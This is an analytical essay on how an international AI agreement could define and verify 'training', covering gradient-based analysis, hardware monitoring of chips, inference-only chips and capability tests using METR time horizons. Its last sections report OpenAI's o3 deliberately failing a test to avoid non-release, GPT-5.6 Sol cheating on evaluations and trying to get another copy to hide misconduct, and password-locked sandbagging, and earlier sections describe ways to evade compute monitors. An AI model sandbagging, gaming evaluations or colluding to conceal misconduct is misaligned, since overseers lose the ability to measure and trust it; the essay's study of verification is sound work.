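The main alternative is to train a generative model on design tasks and then use it to produce proteins. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* reports that designing through a frozen predictor has so far given better results, though it takes more computation. A backward-pass test would therefore treat everyone using the more successful method as training a model, while leaving users of a finished generative model unaffected. Someone could design a harmful protein with either method, but that risk comes from using a finished model, so a definition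 of training is the wrong way to address it.

### Weight gradients without an update

In all of these examples, the gradient is taken with respect to something other than the weights. Training data attribution, which aims to find the training texts that most influenced a particular answer, is harder to separate from training because it computes the same weight gradients.

Suppose the toy model has two training examples, with gradients of −9 and +4 at the current weight, and a new question has a gradient of −2. Multiplying each example's gradient by the question's gives 18 and −8. The researcher can therefore tell, without changing the weight, that a step on the first example would lower the loss on the new question and a step on the second would raise it.

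In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a model with 8 billion weights and, without training it further, computed gradients for nearly all its weights on every text in a collection of 160 billion tokens. That takes about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP by the formula 6 × weights × tokens. The model had trained on the collection twice, so the analysis took about half as much computation as the training.

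The work has other features of training too. Chang and colleagues used optimizer state, scaling each gradient with the averages of squared gradients left by the Adafactor optimizer. They also stored a compressed gradient of 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million texts, a total of about 24 trillion numbers, roughly 3,000 times the number of weights in the model. The optimizer-state rule suggested earlier would still exclude the analysis, because it applies only to numbers kept from one weight update to the next.

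To check their results, Chang and colleagues took real training steps. For each step, they started from the finished model, trained it on a single retrieved text, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. With ten texts for each of 5,415 questions, they took about 54,000 steps for each method they compared. A literal definition based on weight updates would cover these steps, so excluding them would require the exemption for small updates that the software resets.

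### How much computation this takes

A model with 70 billion weights uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to read 1,000 tokens, at two operations per weight per token. If each step of integrated gradients takes three times that, 50 steps take 2.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Analyzing a million such documents takes 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, above the 10²² level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval for training. Skipping the weight gradients reduces the total to about 1.4 × 10²², which is still above that level. Using 10 steps instead of 50 would bring the total well below it.

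Harmless analysis can reach the scale of regulated training, as in this example, but most explanations need far fewer than a million documents. No laboratory appears to have published how much computation it spent on this kind of work in 2025 or 2026, so the best available figures are for individual methods. Most of the totals below are estimates from model sizes and token counts, and only the transcoder figure comes from the researchers.

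| Work | Gradient with respect to | Weights updated | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 70 billion weights, a million documents | input | none | 1.4 to 2.1 × 10²² |
| Attribution patching, same model, a million pairs of documents | activations | none | about 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Circuit tracing, 27 billion weights, one 75-token prompt | activations | none | up to 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Chang and colleagues, 8 billion weights, 160 billion tokens | weights | none, apart from the test steps | about 7.7 × 10²¹ |
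| Training a transcoder for a model with 9 billion weights | the transcoder's weights | the transcoder's | 6.9 × 10²¹ |

Data attribution could grow the most, because its computation increases with both the size of the model and the amount of text. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that another method, LoRIF, has extended gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion weights. For Chinchilla, one pass over all its training text would take about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as training the model did. If the draft treaty's limits applied to backward passes, this analysis would need approval, and it would be illegal for a model trained on twice as much text.

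The transcoder is different because building one is training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for a transcoder with 5 million features that learns from 3 billion tokens. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained one with up to 30 million features on about 16 billion tokens. If computation grows in proportion to both, that run took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, though Haiku's size is unpublished and could change the figure a good deal. The transcoder is a tool for studying a model and adds little to what the model can do.

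### Repairing the test

A drafter could narrow the backward-pass test to read: *An activity is training if it computes gradients with respect to a model's weights and uses them to update those weights.* The first condition excludes integrated gradients, attribution patching, circuit tracing, input searches, guided image generation and BindCraft, and the second excludes data attribution.

Transcoders would still count, and that is hard to avoid without a rule about purpose. A procedure in the draft by Scher and colleagues might help. It lets a technical agency authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities that the agency's director judges safe, unless the United States or China vetoes them. An exception for safety research written into a definition would be easier to abuse, because a developer could describe almost any training run as safety research.

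The words "uses them to update" are also ambiguous. *Follow the Gradient* compares documents by the gradients they would cause, and describes earlier work that chose training data in the same way. If a developer computes gradients for a million documents, trains on the best thousand and discards the rest, all the gradients influenced the final weights, but it is unclear whether the developer "used" all of them. The European Commission settles a similar question about synthetic data by counting the discarded samples, and a drafter could count discarded gradients too.

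The larger drawback of the repaired test is that violations are harder to observe. The original test has an inspector look for backward passes, which take up about two thirds of the computation in a training step, whereas the repaired test depends on whether the weights are updated. For 70 billion weights and a step covering 500,000 tokens, the forward and backward passes take about 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A plain gradient update takes two operations per weight, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, about one part in 1.5 million. Adam's update takes several times as many, still a tiny share. An inspector who detects backward passes can no longer conclude that somebody is training, and whether chip measurements can reveal the update is a separate problem.

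Software doesn't make it obvious whether a backward pass is training a model or only analyzing it. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) notes that all the gradients it needs come from one ordinary backward pass in PyTorch. By default, PyTorch computes the weight gradients in that pass as well. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a library that collects gradients for attribution by wrapping an unmodified training program for a model of 7 billion weights. A single run can therefore train a model while collecting gradients for attribution, so the presence of attribution software doesn't show that the run is harmless.

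An inspector with access to the machines could take a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights before and after a job. Matching fingerprints would prove that this copy had not changed, but the program might have written an updated copy elsewhere. A dishonest developer could also label the job as attribution, save the gradients, and apply them on another machine.

Calculating gradients on one computer and applying them on another is much harder to do repeatedly than once. A saved gradient is accurate only near the weights used to calculate it, so a long run needs thousands of updates in sequence, each followed by new gradients. For 70 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, 10,000 updates would mean sending out about 1.4 petabytes of gradients and receiving the same amount of new weights, and inspectors could look for that traffic.

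The repaired definition also does not cover training without a backward pass, unless "gradients" includes estimated gradients. If estimates count, the definition no longer depends on a backward pass and is close to the broader rule suggested earlier.

Backward passes could still serve as evidence of training. A law could presume that any job with more than 10²² FLOP of forward and backward passes is training, unless the operator shows that no weights changed. The operator has the code, the logs and the weights, so it can prove this more easily than an inspector can disprove it. Chang and colleagues' analysis would fall just below that threshold. A full data attribution for a model the size of Chinchilla would be far above it, and the developer would have to disclose its records to show that it was only studying the model.

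## Hardware measurements: what an inspector can see

The repaired backward-pass test depends on the weight update, a tiny share of the computation in a training step. Whether an inspector can detect the update depends on their access. They might have meters on the building's power and network connections, counters on the chips, access to the chips' memory, or records that allow them to re-run the work on a trusted computer. Each level reveals more than the one before and requires the operator to give up more secrecy.

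| Access | Backward pass | Optimizer state | Persistence | Lower loss or higher capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and network meters | no | no | partly, by limiting what leaves the building | no |
| Counters on the chip | indirectly, through energy and timing | no | no | no |
| Contents of memory | partly, while the program holds gradients | yes | partly, for copies on that machine | yes, with a copy of the weights |
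| Records and a re-run | yes, for declared work | yes, for declared work | partly, as other copies may exist | yes, for declared work |

### Power and network traffic

Meters outside a data center mainly measure how much work is going on inside. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip drew 1 kilowatt, the chips alone would need more than 100 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from the power company.

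The same chips could also draw a lot of power while answering questions for millions of users, though Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud data centers in which inference used less power than training. High power use is therefore a hint of training, but it doesn't show that any of the five tests is met.

An inspector can learn a little more from network traffic. Chips that train one model together have to exchange gradients at every step, which creates a regular pattern of traffic between them. Traffic out of the building is relevant to the persistence test because its volume limits how much anyone could have copied elsewhere. Suppose a chatbot service sends out 400 GB a day by answering 100 million questions with 4,000 bytes each. Copying out a model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each would send another 140 GB, adding 35% to that day's traffic.

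### Nine counters, read once a second

Nvidia's chips continuously report nine measurements: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the host computer. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether these measurements alone can distinguish training from other work.

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200 data-center chip. The paper's breakdown of workloads by category adds up to only 149 in one place and 152 in another. The runs took about 117 chip-hours and produced 445,310 sets of readings. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 others, such as scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs.

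They cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including averages, how much each reading varied, and whether power draw rose and fell in a regular rhythm. A random forest then classified each window. The forest consists of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts a window by a series of yes-or-no questions, and it combines their answers into a probability that the window was recorded during training.

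The version proposed for real use first decides whether the work is machine learning, then whether it is training or inference. For the second decision, it uses only the patterns of power and memory over time, not their absolute levels, because otherwise it might just learn how much memory particular models take up.

The main results were:

- The classifier was right about 98.2% of windows.
- It caught 98.9% of the training windows.
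- It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other windows as training.

These windows came from runs that were not in the classifier's training data, though that data usually included other runs of the same workload. When Rahman and Tajdari left out an entire undisguised workload, accuracy on that workload averaged 97.6%. On kinds of deliberately disguised training that were not in the classifier's training data, accuracy averaged about 92%, but was only 43% to 87% in the hardest cases.

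The classifier also works on unfamiliar chips if it has been trained on enough others. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4% of the time. A classifier trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-center chips, so a regulator would need readings from varied hardware. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed accuracy.

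Reading the nine standard counters doesn't measurably slow the chip, but more detailed measurements do. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method called WAVE that distinguishes types of inference using 24 finer counters. It adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job takes between 13 and 54 hours.

Simpler rules, such as checking only the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, don't work as well on the same chips. Training usually has a characteristic ratio, but Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them had ratios in the training range.

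They expect energy to remain useful even as disguises improve, because training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. The inspector also needs to know how many tokens the chip processed, since inference on three million tokens takes about as much energy as training on one million.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that nobody can remove the extra energy use without giving up the ability to update the weights. But the backward pass uses that energy, so a research job that runs backward passes without changing any weights uses just as much. The energy argument therefore supports the original backward-pass test, which also covers harmless work, and not the repaired test.

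### What an alarm is worth

Even with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, most of an inspector's alarms can be false if training is rare among the work monitored. If 1 window in 100 is training, then 10,000 windows include 100 training windows, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags about 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of the roughly 402 alarms are true.

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97.4% of alarms were true, because more than half of the windows were training (about 54%, judging by their other figures). Training should be much rarer in a data center that is supposed to run only inference. If 1 window in 1,000 were training, about 3% of alarms would be true at the same error rates.

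An inspector can improve on this by judging whole jobs instead of single windows. Scher and colleagues would require approval at 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100 chips take a week to reach. In that week, each chip produces about 20,000 windows. If the classifier's errors were random, it would flag about 620 windows per chip in a harmless job and about 19,900 in a training job, so the two would be easy to tell apart.

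The errors are probably not random, because a harmless program that looks like training in one window is likely to look like training in the next. The classifier might flag it all week, and an inspector would have to identify these programs one at a time by asking the operator for records. The threshold is also adjustable. A regulator looking for secret training could set it low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company that doesn't want to accuse its customers could set it high.

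The 3.06% figure might also change in a real data center. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test large-scale data processing or inference for many users at once, which is the main work of a large chatbot service. They used single machines with up to eight chips, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion weights. They expect training on many connected machines to be at least as distinctive because the machines have to communicate, but nobody has yet tested this classifier at that scale.

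### Cases where the legal tests differ

The classifier's "training" label is no more precise than the examples it learned from. The paper's training workloads are ordinary, such as teaching an image classifier, fine-tuning a language model and training a small adapter. In these workloads the backward pass, the update and the change in the weights occur together, so the classifier did not have to distinguish between them.

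Three workloads discussed in the previous sections count as training under some legal tests but not others: computing gradients to explain a model's answers, using gradients to optimize an input, and training with forward passes alone. The paper describes no runs of any of these. The closest are nine configurations labelled "forward-only execution", in which an image classifier runs without its backward pass and optimizer. The classifier learns nothing, so this is not forward-only training.

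The classifier would probably flag gradient attribution, because the repeated backward passes use a lot of energy and follow a regular rhythm. It might miss MeZO, whose forward passes and memory use resemble inference. If both guesses are right, the classifier would make the same mistakes as a backward-pass test with no repairs.

Checking this would take only 270 more runs (ten of each of the three workloads on each of the nine chip models), about a fifth as many as Rahman and Tajdari have already done. Until somebody does them, the 98.2% result shows that an inspector can recognize conventional training on a small number of chips, but it is not evidence about the cases that a developer and a regulator would take to court.

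### Memory contents and trustworthy readings

An inspector who can read a chip's memory can determine more. Optimizer state keeps a fixed size but changes at every step, so two snapshots taken a few minutes apart would usually reveal it. The snapshots would also show whether the weights had changed, and so whether the repaired backward-pass test's second condition was met. With a copy of the weights, an inspector could also measure the model's loss or run other tests on it.

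Those weights are also the developer's most valuable secret, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would bring together countries that don't trust each other. One alternative is for the chip to check its own computation and report only the result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers ways chips could issue verifiable reports of properties such as the amount of computation used, without exposing other information. It grew out of an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, and covers each mechanism's feasibility, possible attacks and unsolved research problems.

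Even the nine simple counters need some protection of this sort. A cloud company can trust the readings from its own machines, but an operator who owns the machines could send a regulator false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore list three features that chips would need before their results apply to an operator:

- a way to read the counters that the operator's software cannot alter
- a cryptographic signature on every reading, so that nobody can substitute readings from another job or replay old ones
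- a check at start-up that the monitoring program is the approved version.

Measuring power at the wall can expose some false readings from the chip. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with readings from a household smart plug. In ordinary work, power at the wall was about 0.97 times the chip's figure plus 76 watts, so a chip reporting 300 watts should correspond to about 367 watts at the wall. Individual readings typically differed from this formula by about 38 watts. The gap was much larger in some of the disguised runs, because the rest of the computer was doing extra work that the chip's counters did not record. A regulator could install meters on racks and buildings without the chip manufacturer's cooperation.

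### Re-running the work

The most complete check is the one described earlier for saved checkpoints, in which an inspector repeats the declared work on a trusted machine and compares the results. The inspector can then apply all five tests to that job. The code shows whether there is a backward pass and an optimizer, and the inspector can calculate the loss before and after.

This does not show that the developer ran nothing else. A developer could submit accurate records for half of its chips and omit the rest, so an inspector also has to account for how every chip's time and memory were used.

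The Alignment Forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers how strict such accounting would have to be on chips that are supposed to do only inference. To be confident that the checks would substantially slow training with current algorithms, its author would want at least one of three measures:

- proof that the declared work accounts for more than 95% of a chip's computation or memory
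- wiping the chip's memory every few minutes
- re-running outputs closely enough that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden data.

Wiping the memory every few minutes is a physical version of the persistence test. A training program would lose its weights and running averages at each wipe unless it could save them elsewhere and reload them, and an inspector could watch for that traffic.

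The limit on hidden data works in a similar way. If inspectors regularly re-run a service's answers and get the same text, the operator can't be hiding much other data in them. For the chatbot service that sends out 400 GB a day, a limit of 0.01% would be 40 MB a day. Sending out one copy of a 70-billion-weight model at that rate would take 3,500 days.

The 95% figure is less reassuring for a treaty with a low threshold. In a data center with 100,000 H100 chips, the remaining 5% is 5,000 chips. If an operator could combine that spare capacity and run it at full speed, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level of the draft treaty's general ban, in a little over two days. The post's standard aims to slow the most advanced developers, not to catch every run above a fixed limit. Its author does not know of any prototype that meets one of the three conditions.

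### How ready the schemes are

Proposals for verifying an international agreement combine several of these methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which also proposed the checks on random pairs of checkpoints, describes six layers of verification. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. It concludes that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested under attack. Rahman and Tajdari offer their results as evidence for one layer, the monitoring built into chips.

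Scher and colleagues rely more on monitored facilities and on inspectors who read the training code. This approach needs less new technology, but the inspectors still have to distinguish training from inference. The main obstacle Scher and colleagues acknowledge is that governments don't yet want such an agreement.

The right method also depends on what a government wants to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict inference and post-training. A detector that recognizes large training runs provides only the first. If somebody has already trained a dangerous model, inspectors would need to know which model a chip is running, and the nine counters were chosen because they don't reveal that.

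### Chips that can only run models

All the methods above try to establish what a chip did. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a report on a "hardwired pause", which would regulate what a chip can do. Governments would halt the production of chips that can train models and allow only "inference-only" ones. The pause might last about ten years.

Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the report, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations needed to train a new model, and that manufacturers could also set up the chips to run only approved models. Limiting the operations that a backward pass needs would, on its own, have the same main gap as a backward-pass test. A chip that can run any model forward can still train one with evolution strategies, which only require running thousands of slightly altered copies of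 the model.

A chip that accepts only approved models would reject the altered copies, so it would also block forward-only training of the whole model. The researchers seem to have this version in mind. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026), an opinion article by another of the co-authors, describes chips designed only to run approved models. Krueger argues that such chips could not advance AI even if they were stolen or smuggled abroad.

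The most restrictive design builds an approved model's weights into the chip. Three of the report's authors point out in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, that such chips already exist. According to the newsletter article *Hardwired*, the Toronto company Taalas has built one, the HC1, around Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The HC1 stores the weights in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user on about 200 watts, compared with roughly 1,900 tokens a second on the fastest earlier hardware for that model. These figures have not been independently tested.

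TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, explains that these chips emerged because moving weights between memory and processor uses so much power. They were not developed to enforce a treaty. Their commercial weakness is that developers replace their best models quickly, which makes a chip tied to one model obsolete. Mint predicts that a pause on new models would remove this problem and make the chips more attractive.

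The HC1's weights are fixed, but it also has a small rewritable memory that holds the conversation cache and LoRA adapters for fine-tuning. The forward-only experiments suggest that somebody could optimize an adapter without a backward pass. The fixed model would limit any gain, but a regulator would have to decide whether approved chips may load any adapter or only approved ones.

Enforcing the proposal depends on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that tracking new chips is much easier than tracking those already sold. It warns that this could change if production spread to more places or, more speculatively, if a new manufacturing method made today's giant factories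 unnecessary.

Existing chips are harder to control because they can already train models. Governments would have to find, register, and monitor them, and eventually retire them. Fithian expects business records to exist for most of them, since a company that buys $10 million of computer equipment reports it to the tax authorities to reduce its tax bill. Krueger estimates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. That figure comes from the report's own analysis, and its authors favor the policy or at least regard it as feasible.

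Whether 99.9% is enough depends on the size of violation that matters. Suppose there were 20 million such chips, each equal to an H100. The missing 0.1% would be 20,000 chips, a fifth of Fithian's minimum for GPT-6 Astra, so a comparable run would take at least five times as long, or 20 to 30 months. But they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours. This hidden stock would be a modest problem for a pause meant to stop models beyond the current frontier, but a serious one for the limits that Scher and colleagues propose.

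Mint accepts that cheating could become easier to hide as training algorithms need less computation, and that the length of a feasible pause depends on how fast this happens. It would also allow some training to continue in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared work. Inspectors there could use records and re-runs, since the researchers would have agreed to disclose what they were doing.

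A rule about chips avoids some of the difficulties of defining training. A manufacturer knows before production starts whether a design can run a backward pass or accept unapproved weights, and inspectors can examine one design instead of watching millions of chips. But the rule is much less selective. Besides blocking frontier runs, it would stop a hospital from training a small model to read X-rays, unless the hospital obtained access to a preserve or kept an old chip.

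It would also leave governments with the original problem for years, because inspectors would still have to determine whether the old chips were being used for training until inference-only chips replaced them. Fithian says researchers are still developing the tools for this and will probably need some time to make them reliable. The delay doesn't worry him much because a run large enough to advance the frontier is so hard to disguise. That reasoning doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which can change what a model does with a small fraction of the computation.

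## Capability tests: measuring what a model gained

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous with too little computation for hardware monitors to notice. A capability test would still register the change, because inspectors compare what the model can do at two dates and don't need to know how it got there. One possible wording is: *An activity is training if it changes a model's stored weights and raises its score on an agreed set of tasks by at least X.*

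A capability test arguably fits the rule's purpose better than the other four tests. The rule exists to keep dangerous capabilities from appearing, and computation and loss are only indirect signs of them. Under a capability test, backpropagation, evolution strategies and merging two models all count as training if they make a model better at the tested tasks. Attribution, protein design with a frozen network and ordinary rounding don't count, because they don't make the model better at anything.

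The choice of tasks limits this advantage. If every task concerns programming, a developer could train a model to help with dangerous biology without raising its score. Inspectors also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Suppose a model could plan a cyberattack but refuses to, and somebody fine-tunes it until it stops refusing. If inspectors test it before and after fine-tuning with safeguards on, its score on such tasks rises sharply. If they switch the safeguards off for both tests, the score barely changes, although the model is now more dangerous to release.

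### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model would complete in half of its attempts. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures.

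Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the original curve as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. With α = 4 and β = 0.5, a 64-minute task gives 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, which is a 73% chance of success. At 256 minutes the right side is zero, so the chance is 50%. The model's 80% horizon is about 37 minutes.

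METR's estimates have wide margins of error, partly because rerunning a model on the same tasks adds little information. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Narrowing the margin therefore requires more tasks, and long tasks take skilled people days to complete.

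According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

Human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. When they re-estimated the time horizons of 26 models, they found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. It is therefore much easier for a model's horizon to grow from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but if a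 treaty were triggered by a doubled horizon, the trigger would reflect a much smaller gain in capability for a model at 5 minutes than for one at 5 hours.

A horizon also depends on the kind of task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits the same curve to mathematics puzzles and treats the results as summaries of one benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model.

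### Could anyone prove that a horizon had doubled?

Suppose a treaty counts an activity as training if it doubles a model's 50% horizon. Two models from 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, can stand in for the model before and after the activity, although different companies made them.

METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's horizon in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours, the trigger is 32 hours.

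| Treatment of cheating | Sol's horizon | 95% interval | Doubled from 16 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | no, but the interval includes 32 |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | yes, but the interval includes values below 32 |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none stated | yes |

METR does not consider any of these values a robust measurement. The trigger is just as unclear, because Sol had to reach 17 hours if Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, and 110 hours if it was 55. A developer and a regulator could therefore disagree about whether Sol met the trigger, and each could defend their answer with METR's figures.

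Two models' intervals can overlap even when the gain is large, though a larger gain should be easier to prove. In November 2025, METR estimated the horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2.7 hours, with an interval of 1.25 to 5.8 hours. Sol's estimated horizon is 4.2 times as long when cheating counts as failure, but its interval starts at 5 hours, below the top of the older model's.

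That pairing of extremes is unlikely, so a fairer calculation combines the two margins of error. If they are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the ratio has a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 15, and the chance of a true doubling is about 87%. A court that asked only whether a doubling was more likely than not would find that Sol met the trigger. If the treaty required 95% confidence in a doubling, the measured ratio would have to be about 6. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. At that pace, a developer would take about ten months to reach a ratio of 6.

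Treating the errors in the two measurements as independent is a rough assumption. When two models face the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises both measured horizons, so part of the error cancels in the ratio. But METR measured the older model before METR switched to its current, larger suite, which makes this comparison less reliable. In March 2026 METR also corrected a calculation mistake that had affected its published values. An agreement would need to require inspectors to keep the old model and recalculate both horizons with the same tasks and method. Otherwise, a correction could create or erase an apparent doubling.

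### Indexes and real work

A capability index is less sensitive to any one set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. New results can therefore change a model's score even if the model has not changed.

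The index also gives different rates of progress depending on who calculates it and which models they include. OpenAI's internal version shows the best models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, gives a rule of thumb that about 5 points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the time horizon would double every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch's.

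Anthropic's version produced a bigger disagreement. The company had reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said this could be too high because the index favors tasks that are easy to check and because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a treaty's trigger were a doubled pace, the interval would neither establish nor rule out a violation. A regulator who saw only public models would have started from the lower figure.

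Benchmark gains don't translate directly into gains at work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Naam calculates that at 80% reliability, the agents can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

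A drafter might prefer to measure success on real work because it is closer to what a model would do in the world, but the tasks can change between measurements. OpenAI cautions that its employees may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If researchers delegate harder work every month, a better model can have the same success rate as its predecessor. Only a fixed set of tasks allows a fair comparison between two dates, and a fixed set becomes less useful over time.

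### One model, two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about half a percent. That September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Later models can hardly score higher, so a capability test that uses this benchmark could no longer detect a gain from Astra's level.

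Astra also scored 62.7% the same day with the benchmark's neutral software, compared with 99.9% with an adapter that rival developers cannot use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Such software, called a harness, passes the puzzles to the model, returns its moves and manages the information it sees. The weights were the same in both cases, so the better harness raised the score by about 37 points without any training.

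Under a test based only on scores, switching harnesses would count as training. Requiring the activity to change the stored weights prevents this, but a developer could still hide a gain by measuring the starting score with a different harness. Suppose a company's model scores 62.7% with the neutral harness and, after further training, 80% with the same harness, a gain of about 17 points. If the company had registered the starting score with the adapter, 99.9%, the later 80% would look like a loss.

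Using one harness for both measurements solves that problem, but inspectors would then miss what a model can do with better software. A rule meant to prevent dangerous uses might need two measurements each time, one with a standard harness to measure the gain and one with the best available harness to assess the danger.

### Scores that are too low

Even with good software, testers may also fail to get a model's best performance, a problem researchers call under-elicitation. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a treaty review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), notes that small changes to prompts can shift results significantly. To reduce the problem, METR tries different harnesses on a separate set of tasks before the real test and checks that the model had enough room to finish its work. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

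Outside testers often have less time or run narrower tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Its staff said they did not intend the work to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

Under-elicitation, or failing to draw out a model's full ability, makes the model look weaker than it is. When inspectors compare two versions to measure a gain, the effect of this error depends on which version they under-elicit. If they get poor results from the first version and learn to prompt the model properly only before testing the second, they will record a gain that training did not cause. If they under-elicit the second version, they will miss a real gain. The developer therefore has reason to help with the first measurement and be less helpful with the second.

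Models can also lower their own scores. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, described an experiment with OpenAI's o3. They gave it a chemistry test along with documents stating that a model scoring above 50% would not be released. In some runs, o3 deliberately answered questions wrong to stay below 50%. The researchers designed the scenario to provoke this behavior, so it doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary tests. But a capability trigger creates a similar situation for any model with information about the law.

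A model must recognize a test before it can adjust its behavior to it. METR observed that Sol was considerably aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Its cheating raised its score. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents. It would worry more if it saw much less misbehavior in future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

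A dishonest developer could deliberately produce the same effect by training a model to fail test questions unless the prompt contains a password. An inspector with the weights could try to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning a copy on similar tasks, but developers are least willing to give that kind of access.

### Thresholds in use and under discussion

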